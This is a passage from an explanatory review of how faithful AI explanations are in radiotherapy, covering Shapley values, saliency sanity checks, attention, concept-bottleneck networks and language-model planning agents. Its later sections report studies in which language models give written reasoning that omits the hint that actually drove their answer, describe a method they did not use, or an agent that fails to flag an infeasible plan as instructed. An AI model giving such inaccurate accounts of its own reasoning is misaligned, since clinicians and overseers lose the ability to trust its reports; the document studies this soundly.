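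Explanations that help users make better decisions are not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting never reflected how the model reached its answer.

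An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the most dangerous kind, because it gives readers no reason to check it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which is about language models' explanations of their own answers, gives the example of a doctor using clinical decision support who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it and may then choose the wrong treatment.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation much shorter than the model leaves something out, so Rudin holds that no post hoc explanation can be wholly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, and they recommend asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or group of inputs. If the explanation is itself a small model, developers can measure how often its outputs match those of the black box. A heatmap or a list of scores needs other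 tests because it doesn't make predictions.

### Two dose measures that always match

Shapley values account for the whole prediction, which makes them seem like a good candidate for a faithful explanation. However, two standard versions can divide the credit among the inputs in incompatible ways.

Imagine a model with two inputs, mean lung dose *D* and V20 *V*. Its developers have rescaled both so that 0 means low and 1 means high, and in their patients the two always take the same value. The model ignores V20 and predicts a pneumonitis risk of

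$$f(D, V) = 10\% + 20\% \times D$$

Half of the reference patients have low doses and half have high doses, so the average prediction is 20%. A patient with high doses gets a prediction of 30%, which leaves 10 percentage points to divide between the two inputs.

To do this, the software needs a prediction for when it knows only some of the inputs. The marginal version fills in the unknown inputs from randomly chosen reference patients. The conditional version uses only reference patients who share the known values. If *S* is the set of known inputs and *X* stands for a random reference patient, the two versions are

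$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

For the patient with high doses, they give these predictions:

| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Mean dose | 30% | 30% |
| V20 | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only when the software is given V20 alone. The marginal version then draws the mean dose at random, so half of the draws are low and the average stays at 20%. The conditional version uses only patients with a high V20, all of whom have a high mean dose, so the average is 30%.

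The Shapley values are again averages over both orders. In the marginal version, mean dose adds 10 points whether it comes first or second, and V20 adds nothing, so mean dose gets all 10 points. In the conditional version, whichever input comes first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. In general, if the prediction differs from the average by Δ, the marginal scores are Δ for mean dose and 0 for V20, and the conditional scores are Δ/2 each. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) derives both results for an abstract model of this form.

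The marginal scores measure how the output depends on an input when the others do not change with it. The conditional scores measure how much knowing an input's value helps us predict the model's output. Knowing that V20 is high helps a lot, even though the model never uses V20. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the marginal version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data.

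The difference matters to a planner when a plan changes one measure but not the other. For example, evening out the dose across a lung can lower V20 without changing the mean dose. A planner who read the equal split as advice might do this and find that the predicted risk had not changed.

The marginal version also has a weakness, because its scores can depend on predictions for unrealistic patients. Suppose one model uses only mean dose, another only V20, and a third the average of the two. All three give identical predictions for every patient in the example. The conditional scores are 5 and 5 for each model, so they cannot show which input it uses. The marginal scores can, but only because the software runs the models on unrealistic patients, here those with a high V20 and a low mean dose. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that a model has to extrapolate in such cases,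 which can lie far outside its training data.

Whether the marginal scores are faithful depends on which inputs we use to compare the models. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Under this assumption, the three models should get the same explanation if we compare them only on real patients, where their predictions match, but they are different models if we compare them on every possible input.

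### Choosing between the two versions

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one for explaining a model, because the model's inputs cause its output and the explanation should show what happens when someone changes those inputs. They also note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but computed the marginal version as an approximation, which encouraged other researchers to make the software more conditional in the belief that this would improve it.

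The conditional version credits unused inputs in real data too. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model to records of 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of ten inputs, but the conditional version also credited the other seven. They also found that the conditional version is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If no two patients have exactly the same value for any input, as is likely with doses, knowing any one input identifies the patient. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all possible orders gives every input the same credit. Grouping similar values reduces the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi could not say how much grouping is right.

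Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose, and tested this on two tasks. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's inputs to the average one at a time, starting with the input that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The test's design partly guarantees this result, because in a linear formula the marginal ranking picks the inputs whose replacement changes the output most.

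They also looked for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory wants correlated candidates to share the credit, since the model may have picked one of them arbitrarily. A physicist checking a pneumonitis network before clinical use wants to know what the network responds to, so the marginal version is the better choice.

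Credit for an unused input could also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its developers deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years among 25,535 people without using body mass index, and the conditional version still gave that index some credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more critical of both versions, partly because the conditional one needs a further model of how the inputs are related.

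### Randomising the network

A test of faithfulness must be one that an explanation can fail. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for heatmaps. If a heatmap describes a trained network, it should change when the network loses what it learned, and both tests check for this change.

In the parameter-randomisation test, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, in 17 steps from the output layer back to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

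Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps passed because they changed when the network was randomized. Guided Backprop, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients at each layer, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM heatmap, failed for the same reason. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear on one of the visual measures, where its similarity score was about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

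With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several steps of randomisation. The correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them. The method multiplies slopes by the input's values, so the shapes in the picture show through even when the slopes are random. A person looking at the map could easily miss that the network no longer worked.

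The data-randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. In these experiments, the network memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit in each picture. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map looks the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot have explained the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

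The maps that failed look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. On a CT scan, organs and tumours have edges, so a method that marks edges would highlight anatomically sensible places whatever the network computed.

Later work supports and limits these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object and passed. One likely reason is that when a picture shows a single object on a plain background, the saliency maps of trained and random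 networks both have little else to highlight.

Passing the parameter test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A program that turned a model's weights into a pattern of random dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes, because a newer kind of image network passed, that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the test more defensibly, to rule out methods. It holds that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same when the weights are randomised.

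### Disagreement between methods

Another way to look for unfaithful explanations is to explain the same prediction with several methods and compare the results. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Two methods could therefore easily rank different inputs as most important for the same patient.

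Disagreement between methods shows that a hospital cannot treat them as interchangeable, but not which of them is wrong. The two Shapley versions give different results for V20, yet both are correct because they measure different things. Agreement also proves little, because two methods that both respond mainly to edges will produce similar heatmaps.

The survey traces many disagreements to the hidden choices behind each method, such as the reference patients, and recommends that researchers report these choices alongside the scores. A physicist could then at least tell whether two rankings answered the same question.

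### The impossibility theorem

Knowing how a method works may still not be enough to use its scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what users can infer from scores about how a model's output would change if one input changed. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** This is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, with the average prediction over the reference cases as the baseline.
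- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up one curve per input, each input's score depends only on its own curve.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. A single input is enough to show the problem with completeness. Suppose networks A and B use only the mean lung dose. Both predict a 25% risk for a patient at 15 Gy, and both predict 20% on average over the reference patients. Around 15 Gy, A's prediction rises with dose, while B's falls because of a quirk in its training data. Completeness requires the dose's score to be 25 − 20 = 5 points for both networks. A planner who sees "+5" cannot tell whether lowering the dose would lower the predicted risk, and a doctor cannot tell that B has learned an absurd relationship between dose and risk.

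The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a planner uses the score to decide whether the prediction rises or falls with dose. Let specificity be the planner's worst-case chance of being right about a model that rises, and sensitivity the worst-case chance for a model that falls. Then, whatever rule the planner follows,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 50% for each, which already reaches this limit, so the planner has no guarantee of doing better than someone who ignores the score.

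The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the patient's value and that some reference cases lie further away. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with a wide range of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linear formulas do not, and the usual methods recover their behaviour correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of one-input formulas too simple for the theorem to apply, and proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of them. They cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival comparison. A zero score does not in general justify that conclusion.

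Because the theorem concerns the worst case, ordinary training might rarely produce networks like B. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five datasets of measurements and three of small images, training ten networks on each. To get the correct answers, they varied one input by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the case, sometimes did much better on the measurements, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

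These experiments give reason for caution in radiotherapy, but they did not test it, as none of the eight datasets is clinical. For the images, the researchers asked about individual pixels, whereas a doctor reads a heatmap by region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates the theorem by describing it as proof that no method can meet a few reasonable requirements at once. SHAP meets both requirements, and the theorem shows that meeting them does not make its scores a reliable guide to what would happen if an input changed.

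*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. In the dose example, treating mean dose and V20 as one input called "lung dose" gives it 10 points under both Shapley versions. The two versions then agree, but readers can no longer tell from the score which measure the model uses.

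Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. In their example, a watermark appears in ten pixels of an image, and the question is whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. For a network that takes a second per scan, that is about five and a half hours of computing. A planner's question often takes less computing, since comparing the predicted risks of two actual plans requires only two runs.

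### Locating disease and finding faults

Researchers also judge heatmaps by localisation. In medical imaging, a radiologist outlines the abnormality, and the researchers measure how well the bright region matches the outline. A common score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a bright region of 12 cm² and an outline of 8 cm² share 5 cm², the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

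A localisation score is easy to compute, but it measures whether the heatmap matches the location of the disease, not whether it shows what the network uses. A faithful map will score well if the network relies on the tumour, but if the network relies on something else, a faithful map will score badly and an unfaithful one may score well. The score therefore tests faithfulness only when researchers know independently what the network uses, as in the pictures with two objects.

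A map with a poor localisation score can be valuable if it shows that a model is using something other than the disease. Barragán-Montero and colleagues warn in their review about image tags that correlate with the disease, citing 2018 work by Zech and colleagues. In that work, activation maps, which are heatmaps of the same family as Grad-CAM, helped show that a pneumonia classifier was using hospital markers on chest X-rays. Such a marker can help predict pneumonia if one hospital sends in many more cases than another. But it gives no information about the patient's lungs, and the prediction may fail at a hospital with different markers.

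The maps did not have to be perfectly faithful to be useful here. A bright spot over a marker suggests a specific fault, which the developers can test by covering the marker or copying it onto another patient's X-ray and rerunning the classifier. A dark area over the marker is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores it, because attribution methods can miss real influences.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a broader case for using explanations this way. Science often advances through simplifications that are not strictly true, and Oh argues that an approximate explanation can also produce knowledge if researchers acknowledge its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests. Oh reads the results of Bilodeau and colleagues as a reason to prefer methods built for a specific task over general ones such as SHAP. The argument is persuasive for a research group that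 uses a heatmap to form a hypothesis about which part of the lung is most sensitive to radiation, because the group can then test the hypothesis in other patients. Oh limits the defence to scientific uses of models that researchers can access, so it is less useful to an oncologist who is using a proprietary product to treat a single patient and has no time to run an experiment.

### How often researchers test explanations

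Most research on cancer imaging does not include such tests. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, of which 305 relied on post hoc explanations alone. Only 193 of the 371, or 52%, reported any validation of their explanations. The types of validation overlap slightly:

| Type of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Judgement by experts or users | 104 |
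| A mixture of types | 74 |
| Quantitative metrics | 10 |
| Comparison with clinical or biological knowledge | 8 |

The experts mostly judged whether an explanation looked reasonable, which tests plausibility. Comparing explanations with clinical knowledge also mostly tests plausibility, since a network may ignore what doctors know. Tests of faithfulness would mainly fall under quantitative metrics or the mixed group. Even if every study in those two groups had included one, the total would be 84 of the 371 studies, or 23%. The real figure is probably far lower, because Fotopoulos found that the metrics usually measured the quality of the model's predictions instead of its explanations.

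About 45% of the studies on CT, the scan used in radiotherapy planning, reported any validation, compared with 77% of those on mammography. Only 65 of the 371 studies shared their code, so other researchers would struggle to run the missing tests.

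## Models that fit neither category cleanly

Tests of faithfulness usually treat the explanation as separate from the model, but some models have a readable part built in, such as a short list of named findings or a paragraph of reasons that comes before the answer. What a clinician can learn from that part depends on whether the model must use it to make the prediction and whether anyone can check what went into it.

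### Attention weights

Many networks for text and images use attention, a step that combines information from different parts of the input. For each part *i*, such as a word or a patch of a scan, the network computes a vector *v*ᵢ and a weight αᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the step passes on the weighted sum

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Developers can print the weights or draw them as a heatmap. Unlike a LIME coefficient, each weight is a number that the network used, so people may read it as the importance of that part of the input.

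Suppose there are only two patches, and each vector is a single number. The patch over the tumour has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, so it contributes 0.08. The patch over the heart has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1, so it contributes 0.2, more than twice as much. If both values were 0.5, the sum would be 0.5 however the weight was split between the patches. Real networks also stack many such steps, and by the later ones each vector mixes information from much of the image.

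*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights in language tasks often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. It concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and proposed four tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does as well, attention contributed little to that task, so there is little to explain. Another freezes a set of weights and uses it in a simpler diagnostic model. Alternative weights that had reproduced the original predictions did poorly in this test, which suggests that the learned weights contained information about the task. *There is More to Attention* (2025) cites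 a compromise by Bibal and colleagues, who argue that attention can be *an* explanation of a model's behaviour, though it may not be *the* explanation.

On medical images, the results are mixed. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared explanation methods on four tasks, including finding breast tumours and bowel polyps. Attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods designed for transformers. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from models that answer questions about medical images. One of its three checks involved covering patches of a chest X-ray in turn to see whether the patches highlighted by the heatmap affected the output. Every question-answering model tested failed at least one check, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

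A network with attention is still a black box. Its attention weights are part of the model, but the claim that they show which parts of the input mattered to the output is an explanation of the model and needs the same tests as any other heatmap explanation.

### Networks with a readable last step

A concept-bottleneck network makes its prediction in two steps. A first network *g* turns the scan *x* into scores for findings that the developers chose in advance, and a simple formula *h* turns the scores into a prediction:

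$$c = g(x), \qquad y = h(c)$$

Concept activation vectors test whether a trained network responds to a concept such as emphysema. A concept-bottleneck network first scores the scan for such concepts, then calculates its prediction from those scores alone, so emphysema can affect the prediction only through its score.

Take an invented model of pneumonitis risk with two scores between 0 and 1, *E* for emphysema and *F* for scarring of the lung:

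$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -2 + 1.5\,E + 2\,F$$

If the network gives a patient 0.9 for emphysema and 0.2 for scarring, the predicted risk is 44%. Unlike a heatmap, these scores let a radiologist correct the prediction. If the radiologist sees no emphysema on the scan, changing the first score to zero lowers the risk to 17%.

The first step is as unreadable as any other image network. The scores may also contain more information than their names suggest. If developers train both steps together, the network can learn to give slightly higher emphysema scores to scans from a hospital with sicker patients, because this improves the predictions. The formula would look the same, but the emphysema score would partly reflect where the patient was scanned.

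A prototype network uses examples instead of named findings. During training it learns a set of typical image patches, called prototypes, which developers usually match to real patches from training scans. For a new patient, it measures how closely parts of the scan resemble each prototype, then adds up the similarities with fixed weights to produce a score. The doctor sees the patient's patch beside the prototype, along with how much that similarity contributed to the score.

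The sum is easy to follow, but the similarity is harder to interpret. The network compares long lists of internal numbers, and two patches may score as similar because of texture, brightness or scanner noise. A doctor who sees two similar-looking nodules may assume the network matched their shape. A radiologist can look for emphysema on the scan and overrule the score, but has no independent way to check a similarity of 0.83.

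### Neural additive models

A neural additive model has the same form as the additive models that clinicians can read as a set of graphs, except that a small neural network produces each curve. Nobody can read the weights of these networks, but this isn't necessary because each network has one input and one output, so a complete graph shows everything it does. A network that takes a whole scan has too many inputs to graph this way.

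The graph has to be complete, but software draws a curve by computing it at a limited number of points. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can mislead, because a curve that is positive at every sampled point may dip between two of them far enough to reverse the classification. In a plot of risk against mean lung dose with a point every 5 Gy, a planner would not see a dip at 12 Gy.

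They address this with a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. They use it to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of inputs that, when fixed, guarantees a prediction while the others vary within a chosen range. As with a linear classifier, the program can rank the inputs, in this case by how far each could push the score towards the other class. It then searches the ranked list by repeatedly halving it. Once the inputs are ranked, a model with 1,000 inputs needs about ten checks, whereas the usual method needs one for every input and does not guarantee the smallest set.

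Neural additive models use neural networks to store curves. They are interpretable if the number of curves is manageable and the graphs of those curves leave nothing out.

A network can also be trained to explain itself without becoming readable. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, built networks with two outputs, a prediction and a set of inputs that should be sufficient for it. Training minimises

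$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises sets that fail to preserve the prediction when the other inputs change, and the third penalises large sets. The model produces the explanation together with the prediction, so the explanation is not post hoc, but the model is still a black box. Training encourages the sets to be sufficient but does not guarantee that they are for a particular patient, so someone still has to test them.

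### A planner with human actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using numerical rewards for good results. *An Interpretable Planning Bot for Pancreas Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy* (Zhang et al., 2020) describes a program trained this way that adjusts the optimiser in steps, as a planner does. Its developers represented the state of a plan with features that planners watch, and limited the program to actions that planners commonly take, such as tightening the dose limit on an organ near the tumour. In 24 test cases, its plans met all the clinical constraints and covered the target about as well as the clinical plans.

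The program scores each action with a weighted sum of the plan's features and generally takes the action with the highest score. The developers could display the weights as a table and compare them with what planners know, so the choice of action is interpretable, at least to someone who understands planning. Familiar actions alone would not make the program interpretable, since a large network could choose among them for reasons that nobody can follow. The weights are less intuitive than those in the dysphagia formula because each score estimates the reward over all the remaining steps, not just the next one.

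### Language models that plan and evaluate treatments

Newer planning programs use large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. These models can give a reason for each planning step in ordinary sentences. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025), the model set a starting limit of 45 Gy for the median dose to the pharynx. Its written reason was that the limit was "well below the current dose, but not so low as to risk infeasibility".

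The reason is plausible because a planner might well give the same one. A developer could test whether it is faithful by changing the current dose and running the model again. If the model still produced 45 Gy, the number probably came from another source, perhaps planning guidelines in its training data.

SAGE, a system from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, plans radiosurgery, which treats brain tumours with a large dose of radiation in a single session. In each round of planning, a language model receives the current dose measures, writes out its reasoning and proposes new priorities for the optimiser. Commercial planning software then computes the dose. Planning stops when the plan meets every goal or after ten rounds.

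In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) tested SAGE on 41 past patients. SAGE's plans had a median target coverage of 96.8%, compared with 96.5% for the plans actually used, and the main measures of plan quality did not differ significantly. They describe SAGE's written reasoning as an auditable log. They analysed it by searching for typical phrases, counting "at the cost of" as weighing a trade-off and "would exceed" as checking a limit in advance. They found 609 instances of the first behaviour and 457 of the second, compared with 7 and 0 for a language model not trained to write out its reasoning.

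The counts show that the text resembles planning, but not that any sentence in it changed the priorities. The other model's plans also met the clinical criteria for target dose, so an acceptable plan did not require long written reasoning. The reasoning may still have helped, because the reasoning model came closer to the clinical plans in how tightly the dose fitted the target, but the two models' differences in size and training could also explain this.

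Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, later examined the logs of 39 further SAGE runs. Of these, 35 met every goal, and in each of the other four, one goal failed at every attempt. The model named the failing goals correctly in all 88 of its replies, which anyone can confirm by comparing the replies with the dose measures.

In one of the four runs, the model had instructions to flag the plan as not feasible if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts. The maximum dose failed ten times, but the model never flagged the plan. This may be because the software showed the model only its three latest attempts. In its written reasoning at the seventh attempt, the model counted three attempts and put off the flag. Developers can test this explanation by giving the model the attempt number. Like a heatmap that highlights a hospital marker, the written reasoning is useful here because it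 suggests a fault that someone can then confirm.

Nusrat and Thind also tested language models on planning requests that were impossible to meet. In ten cases, the target overlapped the jawbone, and the goals demanded a high dose to one and a low dose to the other. If the two share *O* voxels, and the goals allow at most *m* underdosed target voxels and *n* overdosed jaw voxels, the request is impossible when

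$$O > m + n$$

With 100 shared voxels and allowances of 40 and 30, at least 30 voxels must break one goal or the other. A hand-written rule that did this arithmetic caught nine of the ten cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught half when it reviewed the request before a script did the planning, and a quarter when it did the planning itself. When it missed a case at the review stage, its explanation was that no incompatibility had been demonstrated. A physicist could easily accept that explanation, although the case summary contained the numbers needed to disprove it. The readable rule did better, but it covers only the conflicts its writers anticipated.

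### A report written from readable calculations

Language models are easier to check when other software does the calculations. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System*, built such a system at the Mayo Clinic. One program divides each of a treatment plan's dose measures by its limit, combines the results into a score, and estimates the plan's rank by comparing it with similar earlier plans. Another lists the limits that the plan exceeds. The language model calls these programs and writes a short summary.

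On 62 test plans, every rank and every exceeded limit in the summaries matched the programs' output. The developers have yet to test whether the evaluations agree with an oncologist's judgement. The paper reports 614 plans overall, but the 579 in the library and 62 for testing add up to 641, so some test plans may also have been in the library. That could make the estimated ranks look more accurate than they are, but it would not affect the match between the summaries and the programs' output.

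Because the scoring is a formula, readers can check the reasons given for it. The score is the geometric mean of the measures, each expressed as a percentage of its limit, (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*). Low values can hide a large violation in this score, although Cui and colleagues write that the geometric mean prevents this. A plan at 150% of one limit and 20% of another scores 55, which appears better than the 60 for a plan at 60% of both, since lower scores are better. An ordinary average would give 85 and 60. The separate list of exceeded limits would still show the violation.

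The evaluation is interpretable even though a black box writes the report, because staff can check each number in the text against the program that produced it. They have no such source for checking the reasons SAGE gives for changing a priority.

### Whether written reasons reflect the computation

A language model writes its reasoning, called a chain of thought, one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If *x* is the question and *c* the written reasoning, the model *M* produces its answer *y* from both:

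$$c \sim M(\,\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\,\cdot \mid x, c)$$

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike a post hoc explanation. But the model may still get the answer directly from the question, whatever the reasoning contains. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is not enough to make a model interpretable. In its sample, 16 of 42 medical papers that used chains of thought treated them as a form of interpretability.

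*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Blanking out one step of the stated reasoning at a time changed the answer for only about 10% of steps. By itself, this is weak evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, since a good argument can still hold without one of its steps. The results were more worrying when the prompt included a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74 to 85% of cases, but Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

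Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinically important words in the questions given to models. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and a small model still reasoned about the acute form. Among models whose reasoning was available, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so an unchanged answer was usually not an error. The error was in the reasoning, which described a different question from the one asked. Most of these models were small, and stronger ones may do better.

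In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to tests that judge an explanation by whether it mentions a hint given to the model. A short text cannot include everything that affected an answer, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. When they sampled 16 explanations from a small model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting. They also found that reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry part of its effect to the answer. The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is fair, but it is of limited help to a physicist, who normally sees one explanation and needs to know whether it left out the main reason.

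How much the written reasoning affects the answer also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step and made a small model continue from there. The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, but in 40.9% for a set of harder reasoning problems. On the easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer despite the inserted error, which might help explain why, in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), correct answers to 150 medical questions often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones.

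Even when a language model's written reasoning affects its answer, a reader may not be able to tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps each began with a statement that there might be an error, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Other language models given the text were only partly able to identify the important steps.

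These experiments used exam questions and puzzles, so they do not show how faithful the reasoning is in treatment planning. Planning is hard enough that the written reasoning may well affect the result. Developers could test this by editing one sentence of SAGE's reasoning, for instance to name a different organ, and checking whether the proposed priorities change. Until someone does this, the reasoning is best treated as an untested explanation of a black box. The proposed priorities and the resulting dose are a more reliable record, because they are what the system did.

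### Reverse-engineered networks

Another approach is to study a model's internal components rather than what it writes. Researchers look for groups of activations that represent something recognisable, trace how they affect one another, and alter them to see whether the output changes as expected. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network estimates the sum using something like a lookup table for "near 36 plus near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

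Abdulaal and colleagues (2024) applied a related technique to chest X-rays in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*. They trained a second network to break an image model's activations into features, few of which are active at once, and used a language model to describe each feature from radiologists' reports. They then assembled the descriptions into a report for each new image. The descriptions are themselves explanations and can be incomplete, since a feature labelled "enlarged heart" may also respond to something else. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical work that compares a language model's internal computation with its written reasoning.

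Reverse engineering belongs to explainability, since it is a separate method applied after training, but its aim is closer to interpretability. If researchers understood a component well enough to replace it with a short, readable program without changing any output, that component would no longer be a black box. Current methods are far from doing this for a whole network. Jia and Mu note that tracing circuits takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples.

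### Judging a system part by part

Barragán-Montero and colleagues describe interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on a model's complexity. This description suits models of the same kind, since a decision tree becomes gradually harder to read as it grows, but it doesn't suit a concept-bottleneck network. A doctor can fully understand the network's last step but can't follow the first at all, and a single score for the whole network would hide where the problem is.

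Strictly dividing models into readable ones and black boxes is still useful for a single step of a system, if it is clear who will read the model and how much time they have. For a whole system, interpretability is better treated as a property of its parts. A readable part is most useful when it works from a result that people can check. A radiologist can check an emphysema score against the scan, and a physicist can recalculate a dose measure, but nobody can check an attention weight this way.

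Even the pneumonitis formula may be only the last step of such a system. One of its inputs, V30, depends on the outline of the lungs, which in many clinics now comes from a neural network. Suppose the network misses some lung beside the tumour, and the 64-year-old man's V30 comes out as 15% instead of 20%. The formula would predict a risk of 18% instead of 25%, although every term in it would look correct. The oncologist would find the error by looking at the outline on the scan.

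## What clinicians can check at each step of planning

An outline of the lungs is among the easiest outputs to check, but some outputs can't be checked on the day they are produced. What a clinician needs from a readable model or a post hoc explanation depends largely on what else they can compare the output with.

### Organ contours

For an organ at risk, the oncologist goes through the slices and redraws the outline wherever it leaves the visible edge of the organ. Barragán-Montero and colleagues consider this a rudimentary form of quality assurance, but they also regard the outlining of most organs on CT as close to a solved problem. They cite a network by Nikolov and colleagues with a Dice coefficient above 90% for most organs in the head and neck. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between two outlines *A* and *B*:

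$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Identical outlines score 100%. Very small structures are harder to outline, and scores for the optic nerves can be up to 20% lower than for large organs. Correcting a network's outlines is still faster than drawing them by hand, and took about a third less time for head and neck cancer.

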